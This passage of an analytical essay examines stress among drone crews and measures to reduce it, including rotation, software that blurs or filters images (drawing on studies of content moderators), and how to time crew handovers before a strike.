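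Later surveys of drone crews found similar problems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots surveyed between 2009 and 2011 had high operational stress. The study attributed the stress to long hours, frequent shift changes, low staffing and the "mind numbing" work of watching video for hours. *Reassessment of Occupational Health Among U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Chappelle, Swearingen and colleagues, 2017) says that earlier research had linked crews' stress more closely to such conditions than to images of war.

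This is a good reason to fix the hours before buying software that blurs pictures, but the pictures may still be harmful. Everyone in a squadron works the shifts, but only some see a bystander die, so the shifts can explain most of the squadron's stress even if the deaths do more damage to the people who see them than the shifts do.

Longer breaks also depend on staffing. The Air Force adopted a "combat-to-dwell" policy, meant to balance a drone unit's time in combat with time on other activities. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the service planned to open a new drone wing in 2024 so that a squadron could leave combat operations and concentrate on training. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that the Air Force had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its staffing targets and did not track its overall progress towards having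 enough of them to carry out the policy.

Another audit, GAO's *Air Force*, gives one reason for the strain. In 2008 the Air Force calculated how many pilots some units needed without counting all the tasks those units did, and it had not updated the figure by the time of the audit. The Air Force may have hired more crews since these audits. But GAO examined only staffing, so even if the policy were fully staffed, a study would be needed to find out whether the breaks improved anyone's health.

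### Whether time away restores sensitivity to killing

Moving people out of strike work makes most sense if repetition numbs them and the numbness wears off. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a 2026 review, gives some reason to suspect that repetition is numbing. It says drone operators who seem detached may be morally disengaged, or may be showing the cumulative effect of suppressing their emotions at a screen. It also describes "emotional whiplash", the strain of moving quickly between combat and family life. A crew member who drives home every evening gets hours away from the war, but may never have the long break that a soldier gets after a tour abroad.

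The Air Force surveys don't show whether sensitivity returns, because they measured fatigue, stress and health habits, not how people felt about killing. The closest evidence comes from content moderators, who decide whether violent or abusive posts may stay on a website. *Awe Versus Aww* tested whether pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks would make moderators feel better. More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts. The pictures made little difference, and moderators who had done the job for longer had a more negative experience.

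This result came from a few minutes with a picture of a puppy, so it is weak evidence about longer rotations, such as six months on other duties. The most experienced moderators were more distressed, which counts against the assumption that repetition always numbs people. But a person can be distressed and numb at once, so their distress doesn't show that they remained morally sensitive.

Rotation also spreads the same number of killings among more people. Suppose 20 operators take part in 200 strikes, ten each. If the force rotates 40 people through the job, each takes part in five. If each strike does more harm than the one before, spreading the strikes will reduce the total harm. But if the first strike does most of the harm, rotation will expose twice as many people to it. The moderators' results lean towards the view that harm builds up, though the moderators were reading posts, not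 killing people.

Researchers could directly test whether time away restores operators' sensitivity by taking operators with similar experience and randomly assigning half of them to spend six months as instructors. Both groups would then be asked to carry out the same simulated strikes. If the time away had a useful effect, the returning operators would refuse more of the unjustified strikes without refusing more of the justified ones. Researchers would also need to measure skill at flying and finding targets, which might have declined from lack of practice.

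### Letting software limit disturbing images

Devitt proposes limiting what people see as well as how long they work. On social media, software can remove some material before a human moderator sees it, or change how prominently it appears. Devitt suggests that armed forces could use similar software to assess the damage after a strike, so that people have to look at fewer pictures. The software could also limit how many seconds of disturbing footage people see, or how severe it is. Or it could divide the footage among a team, so that together they witness everything but nobody sees a disproportionate share. Devitt adds that telling teammates about such experiences is known to help people recover from post-traumatic stress.

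Devitt presents these as ideas and reports no test of them. The severity limit is risky because the most disturbing part of a video may be the evidence that the strike killed a child. If software hides that part and nobody else examines it, the damage assessment will be wrong. Dividing the footage among analysts means that someone views every part, but an analyst who sees only one corner of a courtyard may not realise that the people in the other corners were a family. One person would still have to put the findings together, perhaps from written descriptions.

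Researchers have tested milder versions, in which moderators still see every image, but greyed or blurred. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tried this with Google's reviewers during live work. The reviewers could restore the colour, or hover over a blurred image to see it clearly. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) report in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* that with grey images the reviewers were in a better mood and still flagged the most violent pictures effectively, but that the blurring irritated them. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of hate-speech moderation, describes the results more favourably, as a better emotional response with no loss of performance.

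Das and colleagues had online workers sort images as sexual, graphic or safe. A strong blur that the workers could not remove cut their accuracy by 27 percentage points, and a medium one cut it by 12. Workers who could clear a small patch by moving the mouse over it were as accurate and as fast as those who saw no blur. Of these workers, 18 per cent agreed that doing such work as a job would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw no blur. The figure was 51 per cent among workers who had to click to clear a patch, so a small change in the controls may have cancelled the benefit.

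The task took about 14 minutes, and each group seems to have had only 30 to 40 people. Most of the other measures of mood and comfort showed no significant difference. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a removable blur preserves accuracy than that it protects people over a career.

Filters that redraw an image may hide less of what matters than blurring does. Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters*, tested several on 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. A filter that turned a photograph into a grey drawing reduced negative feelings by 30 per cent, and 97 per cent of participants could still tell what the picture showed, compared with fewer than 7 per cent for a full blur. A painting filter reduced negative feelings by 38 per cent, but some people found the painting itself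 disturbing. This part of the study used a different picture for each filter, so the percentages are a poor guide to which filter is best.

A weapon operator also needs to know more than roughly what a picture shows. She may have to tell a rifle from a tripod, and a drawing filter could remove the detail that distinguishes them. Infrared video has no natural colour, so turning it grey would not help her. Operators should therefore not use these filters before a strike. Afterwards, an analyst could sort the footage as drawings and open the originals only where she needed detail. Some of the journalists suggested a similar use of the filters, to prepare themselves for the real image.

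Moderators also differ from operators in that they did not cause what they see, which matters more than the type of picture. Softening the images therefore does moderators no moral harm, but for an operator who approved the strike, a softened picture of its results could act as a moral buffer. *HateBuffer* reports that people found a cartoon filter effective at reducing negative emotions from unpleasant videos. Applied to images of a strike's aftermath, such a filter would resemble the cartoon dog in Cummings's missile-planning software. Analysts who had no part in the decision could use filters with less risk, while the operator received an accurate written account of who died.

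### Relieved an hour before the strike

According to Chappelle, Swearingen and colleagues, a Predator or Reaper can fly for 14 to 24 hours without refuelling. That is longer than any sensible shift, so one crew will often have to finish what another began. Suppose a pilot and a sensor operator have watched a militia commander's house for three weeks. They know that he has a slight limp, that his brother sometimes borrows his truck and that his children come home at one o'clock. A superior approves a strike on the commander when he next drives out alone, probably in an hour. The crew have been working for ten hours, and their relief has just arrived.

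There are good reasons to let the relief crew take over. They are more likely to notice a cyclist approaching the truck. Because they have not spent three weeks building a case against the man, they may also find it easier to doubt what they see than the people who followed the car in Kabul did. And the first crew would not have to watch the death of someone whose children they can recognise.

But the relief crew have never seen the limp, so if the brother gets into the truck, they may kill the wrong man even while paying full attention. Suppose that in 100 strikes like this one, a passer-by approaches in ten and the brother is driving in another ten. The tired crew might miss the passer-by three times and the brother once, for a total of four mistaken strikes. The relief crew might miss the passer-by once and the brother five times, for a total of six. These numbers are invented, but they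 show how a rule based only on alertness can make a strike more dangerous.

The timing of a handover also affects how responsible each crew feels. The relief crew arrive to find the man identified and the strike approved, and can feel that they are only finishing someone else's work. The first crew can tell themselves that they only watched. People already tend to make less effort on a shared task, and after a handover each crew also has a reason to think that the other killed him. Neither crew can make the whole decision well, because the crew that knows more about the man no longer controls the weapon.

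The sensor operator from the first crew could stay for the extra hour. Her only task would be to confirm who gets into the truck, and she could stop the strike if she was unsure. The new crew would search the edges of the picture, which needs fresh eyes. If she spotted the brothers as reliably as before and the new crew spotted the passers-by, the number of mistakes would fall from four or six to two. This would take an hour of one person's time and would not delay the strike. She might also watch the man die, so she should be able to refuse, and another member of her crew could take her place.

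With more notice, the force could avoid the problem by changing crews a day earlier. The relief crew would then spend a full shift watching the man, his brother and his children, and could object before the strike became hard to stop. After three weeks of surveillance, the force can usually spare a day, unless the man is about to disappear.

Both crews should learn what happened, whichever one fires. The crew that spent three weeks identifying the target may have contributed more to his death than the crew that arrived for the last hour. If the man in the truck turns out to have been the target's brother, the first crew is also best placed to work out how the mistake happened.
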